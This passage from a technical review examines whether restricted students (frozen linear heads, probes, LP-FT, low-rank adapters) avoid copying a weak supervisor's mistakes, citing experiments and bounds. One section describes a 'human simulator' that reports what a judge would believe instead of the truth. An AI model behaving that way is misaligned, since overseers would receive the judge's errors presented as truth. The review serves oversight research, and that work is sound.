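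Lang and colleagues derive a bound from this condition. Let $\alpha$ be the supervisor's error rate and $d$ the share of weak labels with which the student disagrees. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and as long as $d$ is not too large,

$$\text{student's error} \le d + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac32c\right).$$

The bound is lower than the supervisor's error whenever $d$ is less than $\tfrac32c\alpha$. Restricting the student to a smaller hypothesis class can raise $c$ but never lower it, because $c$ covers the worst case over the whole class. But the smaller class may fit the weak labels less well, which raises $d$.

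Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into a list of numbers. They used another language model to write paraphrases, and estimated $c$ by searching over students trained on different samples. The table gives the worst student error from five training runs and the bound from a slightly tighter version of the formula.

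| True label | Supervisor's error | Estimated $c$ | Disagreement with weak labels | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, where the estimated expansion was weaker. One dataset with two classes is limited evidence for the theory, although the bound was below the supervisor's error only for the class where the student improved. The estimate of $c$ may also be too high, since the search could have missed the worst case. Computing it also requires correct labels.

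A linear classifier can filter out these mistakes or copy all of them, depending on the features it uses. For the same example, Lang and colleagues describe a second possible student that is also a linear classifier but uses word counts instead of SentenceBERT features. It can reproduce the supervisor perfectly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else.

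Expansion also helps explain why errors on long prompts are easy to learn. A paraphrase of a long prompt is usually long too. If the supervisor is wrong on all long prompts, most neighbours of a mistake are also mistakes, so the student loses few correct answers by copying them.

The theory predicts how a student would behave if it fit the weak labels and treated neighbours alike. Oh and colleagues point out that frameworks of this type generally do not guarantee that gradient training will produce such a student.

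### Errors that reach the student as an average

Being unable to represent the cause of a mistake does not fully protect a student from it. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors relying on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer. A classic example is telling cows from camels when most photographs of cows show pasture and most of camels show desert. A supervisor that has seen few cows in deserts is likely to do worse on photographs of them.

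Their theory compares the share of unusual images, such as cows in deserts, in three datasets. Let the share be $\eta_w$ in the supervisor's training data, $\eta_s$ in the images it labels for the student, and $\eta_t$ in the test data. Suppose the student's features for the background have nothing in common with the supervisor's. With plenty of weak labels, the background then contributes

$$\text{supervisor: } k(\eta_t-\eta_w)^2, \qquad \text{student: } k(\eta_s-\eta_w)^2$$

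to the two models' squared errors, with the same constant $k$.

The student cannot represent how the supervisor's answers vary with the background, so it learns their average over the images it receives. If those images have the same mix of backgrounds as the supervisor's training data, the supervisor's background error averages out, and the student's is zero. If the mix differs, the average is shifted, and the student learns that shift as part of the task. For example, if unusual images make up 40% of the supervisor's training data, 10% of the student's and half of the test data, the student's background error is nine times the supervisor's. The student's other errors may be smaller, so it can still be better overall unless the background matters enough.

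Liu and colleagues tested these predictions with five pretrained vision models on four image datasets, freezing the models and training only classification heads. When the supervisor had learned from data whose labels correlated strongly with the background or a similar feature, students beat it on all four datasets if the weakly labelled images had the same correlation. The gain shrank as those images became more balanced. This is surprising because balancing the data is a standard way to stop a model from relying on backgrounds. But here the supervisor provides the labels, and it mislabels more of the images that break the correlation, so adding such images adds more wrong labels.

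The theory assumes that the supervisor's features are adequate and that its errors come from having few correct labels, so it does not cover a bias that would remain with unlimited data. Because every student trained only a head, the experiments do not show whether a less restricted student would have done worse. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that is more tolerant of wrong labels, rather than to restrict it further. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

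### Why larger students copied fewer mistakes

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, even though the comparison used no early stopping. The trend also appeared when Burns and colleagues measured agreement by cross-entropy instead of by matching answers. They note that restrictions might be more important when the student can fit the weak labels well.

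This may partly explain why the restrictions they tried added so little. If large students already had trouble learning a small model's mistakes, a restriction had fewer left to block. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the students still copied some mistakes. On the language datasets, stopping training at the point that scored best on correct labels gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than stopping at the point that scored best on the weak labels. Better regularisation could therefore have improved the results, but those particular restrictions did not achieve that gain.

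A larger model can represent every rule that a supervisor uses and still have no simple way of representing the supervisor. Suppose a supervisor picks at random between "longer answers are better" and "shorter answers are better" for each label. A student that can represent both rules may still have no simple way of representing the mixture, and may have to treat the labels as noisy evidence for something simpler. A small language model's mistakes could be similarly hard for a large model to represent, because the large model's training did not reward learning how small models go wrong.

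A restriction cannot remove mistakes that the student would make anyway. Consistent with this, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports smaller gains when the supervisor and student already made similar errors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

The same paper compared 130 language models and found that models of similar capability make more similar mistakes as their capability increases. It did not test whether this also holds between a weak model and a much stronger one. If it does, then as models become more capable, students will share a larger proportion of their supervisors' errors before training begins.

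A restriction can also remove useful information. On test questions where the supervisor was right and the strong ceiling (the strong model trained on correct labels) was wrong, the trained students were right 42.2% of the time. They had apparently learned some of these correct answers from their supervisors. A restriction that limits the student to what it had learned before supervision would remove these answers along with the errors.

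### The human simulator

How hard it is to copy a small model may be poor evidence of how hard it is to copy a person. A model that has read a great deal of human writing may represent both whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises a distinction that Paul Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021. Such a model could learn to be a "direct translator", which reports what the model itself represents as true, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

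The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answer whenever the judge is right. When the judge is wrong, only the simulator matches the judge's label, so training on these labels favours the simulator. Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two students are equally good at a task, the one that is better at imitating its supervisor will learn less well from weak labels.

A linear head does not stop the model from learning the judge's errors if the judge's opinion is one of the model's features. Linear regression on the judge's labels then gives that feature a weight of one and the feature for truth a weight of zero, because this fits the labels exactly. A penalty on squared weights helps if the opinion feature is small in magnitude, since it then needs a large weight to fit the labels. The feature is unlikely to be small if predicting people was important in pretraining.

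A strong initial preference for the truth does not protect the student for long either. If the judge is wrong on 20% of questions and the simulator predicts those errors perfectly, a student that reports the truth and treats the errors as random falls behind the simulator by 0.72 bits of evidence per label, as calculated earlier. A student that initially considers the truthful rule a million times more likely than the simulator starts about 20 bits ahead, and 28 labels are enough to erase that lead. Counting each label as a tenth of its normal evidence raises the number to about 280. Preventing the switch altogether would require an upper limit on the total weight of all the weak labels.

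Random errors do not cause this problem. No compact hypothesis predicts them, so the truthful rule, with some allowance for error, remains the best explanation no matter how many labels the student sees.

Burns and colleagues made imitation as easy as they could by putting the weak label into every prompt. Average PGR was then 0.002. With the confidence loss it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. The loss helped on several tasks, but results varied so much that the average is hard to tell from zero.

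They did not repeat the experiment with restricted students. A limit on capacity probably would not have helped, though, because the student only had to repeat a word from the prompt. Any restriction loose enough to let it learn the original task would probably also let it learn to repeat the word.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes using the student's ability to imitate instead of suppressing it. During training, the student is told how good the oversight behind each label is. When deployed, it answers as it would for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the student generalising correctly to an evaluator better than any it has seen.

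### Truth and imitation in the same model

Researchers can test whether a linear probe picks out the truth or someone's opinion if they know that a model represents both. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a particular wrong rule when the name was Bob. On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. When the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation word.

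One of their baselines directly tests whether a linear head filters out a systematic error. They trained probes on Bob's labels, using the model's final-layer features from prompts that named Bob. They then scored the probes against the correct answers by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. On hard questions the average was 0.53, compared with 0.87 for probes trained on Alice's prompts and her correct labels. On subtraction it was 0.37, so the probe ranked false statements above true ones more often than not.

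When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on correct labels for the same Bob prompts, it reached about 0.86. The final-layer features were therefore good enough for a linear probe to do well, but the probes trained on Bob's labels did not find that solution. These models had been deliberately fine-tuned to make Bob's answers easy to read from them, so the result shows what happens when imitation is easy, but not how often it will be.

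The main experiment instead tested whether probes detect the right answer or what the model is about to say. The probes were trained only on prompts that named Alice, where every label was correct. The two kinds of probe cannot be distinguished on those prompts, but they can on prompts that name Bob, where the model says something false.

Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the right answer. The best method was a logistic regression that compares the model's features when a statement is followed by "true" with those when it is followed by "false". It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the training questions were easy and the test questions hard. These figures resemble PGR, but their baseline is a probe trained on Bob's labels, whereas PGR's is a weaker model.

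This result is encouraging for a supervisor who can label easy questions reliably and leave out the rest. With correct labels, nothing in the training data favoured imitation, and a simple probe tended to learn the truth. The baseline suggests that a simple probe would learn Bob's mistakes if the labels contained them, and this result does not show otherwise.

Probes on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's errors, as the model's output did, even though they were trained only on Alice's correct answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe performed nearly as well on the training distribution as the best probe. A classification head usually sits on the last layer, where their probes were less reliable.

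## What happens when only a linear head is trained?

A student with frozen features and a newly trained linear head often beats its weak supervisor. But it usually does worse than a student that can also change its features, in the language-model tests that compare them. Freezing preserves what the student learned in pretraining, but the head can use that knowledge only through a weighted sum of the features.

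### Fitting the head

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run each weakly labelled example through the frozen student and record the activations at one layer. These are the numbers that the layer computes, usually at the last token of the text.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the weak label from these numbers.
3. To classify a new input, compute its activations at the same layer and apply the fitted regression.

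If $h$ is the list of activations, the head's probability of "yes" is

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot h+b)}},$$

where training chooses the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$. Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. A yes-or-no head on one layer therefore has 4,097 trainable numbers, about one for every two million in the full model.

Even a head this small can fit any set of yes-or-no labels on up to 4,097 examples, unless some of the activation vectors are redundant. It can therefore memorise random mistakes when there are few weak labels. It restricts the student tightly only when the examples clearly outnumber the features.

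Fitting the head is a convex problem, which makes it much easier to analyse than fine-tuning. For an example with weak label $w$, the slope of the usual log loss with respect to the weights is $(s-w)h$. Its curvature in any direction $u$ is $s(1-s)(u\cdot h)^2$, which is never negative. The loss therefore has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck, and enough training leads to the same minimum loss from any starting point. (The set of classifiers that a head can express is still not convex, so the misfit theorem does not apply directly.)

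At the minimum, if there is no penalty on the weights, the slopes cancel:

$$\sum_i (s_i-w_i)\,h_i = 0.$$

The remaining disagreement between head and supervisor is then uncorrelated with every feature on the training examples. Suppose one feature measures prompt length and the supervisor answers "yes" too often to long prompts. The head's answers will have the same covariance with length as the supervisor's, so the head learns this bias. A fully trained head can filter out a mistake only to the extent that no weighted sum of its features predicts it. This is why probes could copy the supervisors described earlier that were designed to be copyable.

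### Weak labels can improve the features

Burns and colleagues ran a version of their language experiments in which they froze both the supervisor and the student and trained only a head on each. They trained each head for up to 200 epochs without weight decay, and used agreement with the weak labels to decide when to stop early. Accuracy followed the same trends across model sizes as in full fine-tuning, but was lower.

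Experiments with probes are much faster and showed similar trends, so they were useful for testing methods. With probes, Burns and colleagues first saw gains from the confidence loss and from bootstrapping, in which each model supervises a slightly larger one. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of restricting the student, because the supervisors were probes too, and so these students learned from different weak labels than the fine-tuned students did.

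Another of their experiments separates the features from the head. It used the model's final activations and averaged accuracy over a subset of the language tasks:

| Features | Labels used to train the head | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, frozen | Weak | Below 72% |
| Pretrained, frozen | Correct | 72% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels | Weak | Noticeably below 78% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels | Correct | 78% |
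| Fine-tuned on correct labels | Correct | 82% |

Even when trained on correct labels, a linear head on the pretrained features was 10 points less accurate than full fine-tuning. So for most of these tasks, the best solution was not fully linear in the pretrained model's final activations.

The 78% result is more surprising. Fine-tuning on weak labels, including the wrong ones, produced features that let a new linear head predict the correct answer more often than the original features did. This closed 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%.

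It also suggests that at least some of the copied mistakes come from the way the student's head combines its features. The model with the new head has the same features as the fine-tuned student but is noticeably more accurate, and no head could recover information that fine-tuning had erased.

In the earlier essay-grading example, for instance, fine-tuning might teach the student to measure argument and clarity more accurately, while its head still gives length a weight of 0.5 because the supervisor did. A new head fitted to correct grades would use the better measurements and give length a weight of zero.

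The last 4 points, from 78% to 82%, are harder to explain. The features may contain some of the supervisor's mistakes, or the model may have learned more from correct labels. The new head also learned from correct labels that the student never saw, so its advantage may not come entirely from undoing copied mistakes.

If this picture is right, training only a head restricts the wrong part of the model. It freezes the features, which weak labels can improve, and trains the head, which learns at least some of the mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on the weak labels first, so that the features represent the task more linearly, and then using a simple probe-based method to find the right answer in them. This second head is hard to choose without correct labels, because another logistic regression on the same weak labels would probably bring back many of the same mistakes.

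They point to a similar result from research on misleading cues, in which models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but still had surprisingly good linear representations of the correct concept.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) explains theoretically how weak labels can improve a student's features. In the paper's model, pretraining has identified the small group of $s$ input dimensions that matters for a task, but not the right direction within that group. Training on weak labels then turns the student's features towards that direction. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows as $s^{3/2}$ and does not depend on the total number of input dimensions. A student with frozen features would be limited to the directions it started with.

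The theorem guarantees only that the student's error falls to a limit that includes the supervisor's own error, so it does not show that the student beats its supervisor. The analysis also assumes that the student generates its own training inputs and that the weak labels go through a special transformation, neither of which was part of the original experiments.

### How readable the task is before training

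A head can do well only if pretraining has already made the task linearly readable. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked this across copies of two language models saved during pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The tasks were to judge which of two answers was more helpful or more harmless. For each copy, they fitted a probe to correct labels. They also trained a student on 4,000 labels from a model with about one billion parameters.

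The students failed to beat their supervisors early in pretraining, then improved and levelled off. Over the first 50 copies, the probe's accuracy explained between 44% and 90% of the variation in the student's accuracy, depending on the model and task. The pretrained model's evaluation loss explained between 26% and 45%, and was the weaker predictor in three of the four comparisons and about equal in the other.

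This is reasonable evidence that linear readability matters, but the correlation may overstate how much. Many abilities improve together early in pretraining, so two of them can correlate without one causing the other. Yao and colleagues also describe the student inconsistently, sometimes as a linear head on a frozen model and sometimes as a fine-tuned model. If the model was frozen, the student was a probe, and a close match with another probe on the same model would be less surprising.

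### Frozen image models

Burns and colleagues used an image experiment to test whether a head can draw on knowledge that nobody had labelled. The students were DINO models, which learn from images without category labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories. The heads learned from these labels and were tested on another 10,000 photographs.

Both students beat AlexNet's 56.6%. The head on DINO ResNet-50 reached 60.7%, and the head on the better DINO model, ViT-B/8, reached 64.2%. Both DINO models had been pretrained without category labels. Their features already contained the useful knowledge, and AlexNet's imperfect labels were enough to connect much of it to the right categories.

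Replacing ResNet-50 with ViT-B/8 raised accuracy by 11.2 points when the head was trained on correct labels, but by only 3.5 points when it was trained on AlexNet's labels. Better features therefore did not prevent weak labels from limiting the head's accuracy. This may be because they also gave the head more ways to reproduce AlexNet's mistakes, though the experiment did not test this. The training schedules also differed, with 20 passes through the data for ResNet-50 and 5 for ViT-B/8.

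These heads were also much larger than a yes-or-no head. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, so a head for 1,000 categories has about two million weights. The results show that a frozen student can beat its supervisor, but without a fine-tuned DINO student for comparison, they don't show whether freezing helped.

*Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) found that a linear head could also end up very close to its supervisor. The student was CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, and the supervisors were smaller image classifiers. The task was to sort pictures in six visual styles, such as photographs, sketches and infographics, into 345 categories.

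Averaged over the styles, the supervisors scored 58.5%. A linear head trained only on their top answers scored slightly lower, at 57.7%, while a head trained on their full probabilities scored 61.1%. The strong ceiling was 66.5%.

Li and colleagues then tried a head that stores one vector per category and picks the category whose vector is closest in direction to the image's features. Before training, they set each vector to CLIP's representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". This head averaged 64.7% on the same weak labels.

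CLIP's image features stayed frozen in all of these students, and the new head had essentially as many trainable weights as an ordinary one, so its better result did not come from having fewer weights. It probably did better in part because it started with CLIP's knowledge of the categories. The results for individual styles support this explanation. On infographics, the new head scored 46.1% and the ordinary head with full probabilities scored 35.8%. On quick line drawings, which CLIP recognises poorly without training, the new head scored 48.0% and the ordinary head 48.2%.

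An ordinary linear head has a convex loss, so its starting point would not matter if training always reached the minimum. It can matter when training stops early, as in these runs, which lasted 10 epochs and kept the version that did best on validation data. The new head also ignores the length of each vector, which changes the set of functions it can express, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference. Li and colleagues compared these heads with students that learned part of CLIP's text prompt, but not with students that fine-tuned the image model.

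### Probes as predictors, filters and labellers

EleutherAI tested whether a restricted probe could improve on ordinary weak-to-strong training in open language models. Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B on 25 language datasets, four of which were uninformative because every model scored almost perfectly. The probes used activations from layer 16 of Llama's 32.

One probe was a logistic regression with a ridge penalty of 0.01. The other was a nearest-neighbour probe, which averages the weak labels of the 50 training examples whose activations are closest to those of a new input. A larger penalty or more neighbours restricts the probe more.

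Averaging over neighbours works well against random mistakes. If 20% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random and all 50 neighbours have the same correct answer, the chance that at least half of their labels are wrong is about two in a million. But if the supervisor is wrong on a whole group of similar inputs, most of the neighbours may be mislabelled in the same way, and averaging their labels reproduces the mistake.

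EleutherAI used the probes in three ways:

- **Predicting:** The probe itself answered the test questions.
- **Filtering:** They dropped the 10% of training examples on which the probe disagreed most with the weak labels, then trained the student on the rest.
- **Relabelling:** They replaced the weak labels with the probe's predictions on the same examples and trained the student on those.

All three did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. The probes occasionally beat the ordinary student, but they did badly on many datasets, and some of their PGRs were extremely low.

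The possible benefit of filtering is limited. If 20% of the weak labels are wrong and every dropped example is one of them, the error rate in the remaining data falls to about 11%. If the probe chooses no better than chance, the rate stays at 20% and the student has less data. A probe that has learned the supervisor's systematic errors may do worse than chance, because its predictions match the wrong labels and may differ from some correct ones. EleutherAI also tried TopoFilter, an existing method that uses how examples cluster in feature space to find wrong labels, but it did not help either.

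Relabelling has the same weakness, because the student then trains on the probe's labels and learns whatever mistakes the probe has learned. EleutherAI also had a trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself. Two rounds of this produced no consistent improvement, even though the student's labels should have been more accurate than the originals.

The poor results do not seem to be due to one badly chosen setting. EleutherAI varied the penalty for logistic regression, the number of neighbours for nearest-neighbour probes, and the layer, and no combination was obviously better. Logistic regression did best with a penalty of around 0.01 on the datasets where it worked. Nearest-neighbour probes improved gradually beyond 50 neighbours on a few datasets but got steadily worse on most. Middle layers did slightly better than early or late ones, which fits the earlier finding that middle-layer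 probes on the quirky models were more reliable.

EleutherAI trained the ordinary student in these comparisons with low-rank adapters of rank 8 rather than full fine-tuning. It also used a confidence loss by default and stopped training early using the weak labels. The linear head therefore did worse than another restricted student that could change its features, but the tests do not show how either would compare with unrestricted fine-tuning.

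A newer method also trains a student on a probe's labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that pretrained models already encode information about people's preferences, and that a probe can use it to label data for fine-tuning. The method addresses a shortage of preference labels rather than systematic errors in plentiful ones. It can add useful data by extending a few good labels to new examples, but a probe trained on a supervisor's mistakes may repeat them in the labels it produces.

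### Training the head first

Another way to use a linear head is to train it first and then fine-tune the whole model from there. This method, called LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), aims to keep fine-tuning from damaging good pretrained features. It restricts the student only during the first step.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how the damage happens. Suppose the correct answer is $x_1+x_2$, pretraining has produced exactly this feature, and $x_2$ is zero in every fine-tuning example. If only the head is trained, it gives the feature a weight of 1 and is right on every input, including those where $x_2$ is not zero.

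Now suppose that training changes the feature and the head together, and that the head's weight starts at zero. The training examples contain no $x_2$, so they never change how the feature depends on it. They do change how it depends on $x_1$. With very small steps, training ends with the feature $1.27x_1+x_2$ and a head weight of 0.79, so the model predicts

$$x_1+0.79x_2.$$

This is correct on inputs like those in training but wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero. LP-FT avoids this error by first finding the head weight of 1. The model then makes no errors on the training examples, so fine-tuning does not change the feature.

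Kumar and colleagues tested the idea with correct labels on image datasets. They measured average accuracy on new images like those in training and on different kinds of images, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches.

| Method | Images like those in training | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

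Freezing the features improved results a good deal on different images but lowered them by about 2 points on familiar ones. LP-FT did best on both, beating fine-tuning by 9.6 points on different images but only 0.6 on familiar ones. On one animal dataset, LP-FT also moved the features roughly a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

Burns and colleagues tried LP-FT with weak labels and found no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Their test was preliminary and not thoroughly tuned, so LP-FT may still help, but there are several reasons to expect any benefit to be small.

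Burns and colleagues' main language experiments tested students on the same kind of data that they were trained on, a setting where LP-FT had gained only 0.6 points even with correct labels. The ordinary students' heads also started from the weights that the pretrained model already used to predict the tokens "0" and "1", rather than from random weights. LP-FT is meant to fix a badly chosen starting head, so it had less to fix in these students.

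Weak labels also undermine the method. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the first stage found a nearly correct head. With weak labels, it finds one that matches the supervisor's labels as closely as the frozen features allow, so fine-tuning starts from a head that may already contain some of the supervisor's mistakes.

Finally, LP-FT limits changes to the pretrained features, but on the language tasks, changing them seems to have helped. A head trained on correct labels was 6 points more accurate on features fine-tuned with weak labels than on the original features. The changes might still reduce accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, where Kumar and colleagues found most of the damage from fine-tuning.

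## Do low-rank adapters stop a student copying mistakes?

Low-rank adapters can make it harder for a student to memorise random mistakes, but there is little evidence that they stop it from copying a real supervisor's mistakes. Adapters restrict the student less than a linear head does, because they let training change the student's features as well as the way it combines them. This could be an advantage, since weak labels can improve the features. But Burns and colleagues trained students on weak labels using adapters of different ranks and found no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

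### What the rank limits

With a low-rank adapter, a layer that used to multiply its input $x$ by the frozen matrix $W$ now computes

$$Wx + B(Ax).$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $A$ is $r \times k$ and $B$ is $d \times r$. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, each a weighted sum of the input's entries, and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the output. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the student is initially identical to the pretrained model. An adapter of rank $r$ can change the output in at most $r$ independent directions.

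A rank-1 adapter computes a single number from the input and moves the output along a single direction. This rules out many changes, but not all harmful ones. Suppose the input contains a feature for prompt length, and one direction in the output makes the student more likely to answer "yes". The adapter can connect the two, so the student can still learn a supervisor's bias towards answering "yes" to long prompts.

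$A$ and $B$ contain $r(d+k)$ numbers between them, but some of these are redundant. For example, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the product unchanged. Removing the redundancy leaves $r(d+k-r)$ free parameters. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this gives:

| Rank | Numbers trained | Free parameters | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 8,191 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 65,472 | 0.4% |
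| 64 | 524,288 | 520,192 | 3.1% |
| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 12,582,912 | 75% |
| 4,096 | 33,554,432 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

At rank 2,048, the adapter trains as many parameters as fully fine-tuning the matrix would, but it still cannot make every possible change to the matrix.

Burns and colleagues used about 13,000 weak labels in one experiment. People usually adapt many matrices at once, so even a rank-1 adapter can have far more free parameters than that. In a model with 32 layers and two matrices of this size adapted in each, rank 1 provides 524,224 free parameters, or about 40 per label, and rank 8 provides about 320 per label. A rank-1 adapter on just one such matrix has fewer free parameters than there are labels, which might suggest that it has no room for all the supervisor's mistakes.

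Published adapters have similar numbers of trainable parameters. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), which trains language models on spatial reasoning, a rank-1 adapter had 676,416, or 0.09% of the model. Training that adapter was enough for the model to solve all 128 problems in one test and at least 196 out of 200 in another.

Limiting the number of parameters in a low-rank adapter cannot by itself prevent copying. The adapter usually still has many more parameters than there are labels, and the student may be able to learn a systematic mistake by changing only one direction in one weight matrix.

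Rank can still affect how closely a student fits its training data. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), a rank-4 adapter for the language model Gemma 2 9B had about 4.5 million trainable parameters for 10,000 training examples. That is about 450 parameters per example, but fewer per predicted word, since each example contained many words to predict. The final training loss was 1.13 at rank 4 and fell steadily to 0.99 at rank 32, which suggests that a lower rank can weaken the fit even when parameters far outnumber examples.

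### Why low rank might resist random errors

Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, gives three theoretical reasons to expect low-rank adapters to cope well with wrong labels.

The first is a limit on memorisation. If a rank-$r$ adapter on one matrix trains on more than $r(d+k-r)$ examples, it cannot fit some assignments of labels. Each label places at least one condition on the adapter, and a system with more conditions than free parameters generally has no solution.

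The theorem proves only that the student cannot fit some labellings, and a supervisor's actual labels may not be among them. The threshold is also loose for classification, as Steele acknowledges, because the student only has to give the chosen class the highest score, not match an exact output.

Lower-rank adapters did have more trouble fitting wrong labels when Steele trained adapters for 50 epochs on AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic. With correct labels, every rank from 2 to 64 reached more than 99% training accuracy. When many labels were randomly changed, ranks 2 and 4 could not fit all the labels, while ranks 32 and 64 nearly did, even when 40% were wrong.

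Steele's second result balances this benefit against the cost of being unable to learn the task. If $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels and $n$ the number of examples, the expected error is roughly

$$C_1 r^{-2\alpha} + C_2\,\frac{(1+\eta)\,rd}{n},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $\alpha$ measures how quickly a low-rank update approaches the correct one as the rank rises. The first term falls with rank and the second grows with it. The total is smallest at

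$$r^* \propto \left(\frac{n}{(1+\eta)\,d}\right)^{1/(2\alpha+1)}.$$

The best rank therefore falls only slightly as the labels get noisier. With $\alpha=1$, raising the share of wrong labels from 0 to 30% lowers the best rank by about 8%, for example from 8 to 7.3. A sweep that doubles the rank at each step could not detect a change that small.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are random. Its noise term shrinks as $n$ grows, which is right for random flips but not for a systematic mistake such as a preference for long prompts.

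The third result is that the student should learn the correct pattern before it memorises random mistakes. Correct labels tend to push the weights in shared directions, while random mistakes push them in many different directions, so their effects partly cancel. A patterned mistake also pushes the weights consistently, so the student may learn it early.

In Steele's theorem, memorisation begins around a time proportional to

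$$\frac{1}{\gamma\sigma_r}\log\frac{1}{\eta},$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\sigma_r$ is the strength of the weakest correct pattern that the adapter learns. In a rank-8 run on AG News with 30% random flips, the loss on correctly labelled examples did fall first.

But the formula does not support Steele's further claim that a lower rank delays memorisation. The strengths are sorted from largest to smallest, so $\sigma_r$ falls as $r$ rises, and the formula predicts later memorisation at higher ranks. In Steele's runs, however, higher-rank adapters memorised sooner. The runs support an early phase of correct learning, but not the formula's account of how rank affects it.

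To test the second result, Steele trained adapters of rank 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on AG News with 30% of the labels flipped. The best rank was about 8. This shows that a middle rank can be best, but with only one noise rate, Steele could not show that the best rank falls as noise increases. Steele does not report the accuracy at each rank, so it is also unclear how much the choice of rank mattered.

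### Comparing two ranks to find wrong labels

If only a high-rank adapter can memorise a random mistake, then comparing it with a low-rank adapter might reveal which labels are wrong. Steele's method, Rank-Aware Curriculum Training, does this in four steps:

1. Train a low-rank and a high-rank adapter on the same labels, by default at ranks 4 and 16.
2. For each example, subtract the low-rank adapter's loss from the high-rank adapter's loss.
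3. Flag the label as wrong if the difference is far enough below zero.
4. Optionally, train a new low-rank adapter on the remaining examples.

Suppose the high-rank adapter gives a wrong label a probability of 0.8 and the low-rank adapter gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.22 and 2.30, so the difference is −2.08 and the method flags the label. If they give a correct label probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95, the difference is only −0.02.

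With 30% random flips on AG News, the method flagged 91.1% of the wrong labels, and 91.1% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Dropping the flagged examples would reduce the share of wrong labels from 30% to about 4%. Yet the method's accuracy was 91.46%, compared with 91.53% for ordinary training on all the labels. The random flips apparently did so little damage that removing them could barely improve accuracy.

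Results on other datasets were mixed. On IMDb film reviews, accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 88.0% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was 47.4%, compared with 46.7%.

The parameter count does not fully explain why the method detects mistakes so well. Steele's argument assumes that wrong labels far outnumber the low-rank adapter's free parameters, but at most 36,000 of the 120,000 training labels in AG News were wrong. At rank 4, adapting two 768 by 768 matrices in each of DistilBERT's six layers gives about 73,500 free parameters. The two adapters may have differed more in how quickly they memorised mistakes than in how many they could eventually memorise.

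The method would probably miss mistakes that follow a pattern. If both adapters learn that the supervisor says "yes" to long prompts, both will have a low loss on the wrong labels that result, and the difference between their losses will be close to zero. A correct label could look more suspicious if the supervisor's reason for it is too complicated for the low-rank adapter to learn.

All of Steele's wrong labels were random flips. None of the experiments included full fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether LoRA copes better with wrong labels than unrestricted training does. Steele cites *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman and colleagues (2024), for the claim that it does. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, summarise the same paper as finding that LoRA often learns new tasks less well than full fine-tuning but forgets less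 of what the model already knew. A student could forget less and still learn wrong labels.

### Error does not rise steadily with rank

*LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (Ma, 2026) provides much of the missing comparison. For each rank, Ma compared adapters with full training of the same matrices, using the same examples and wrong labels. In both cases, the rest of the model stayed frozen except for a new classification head.

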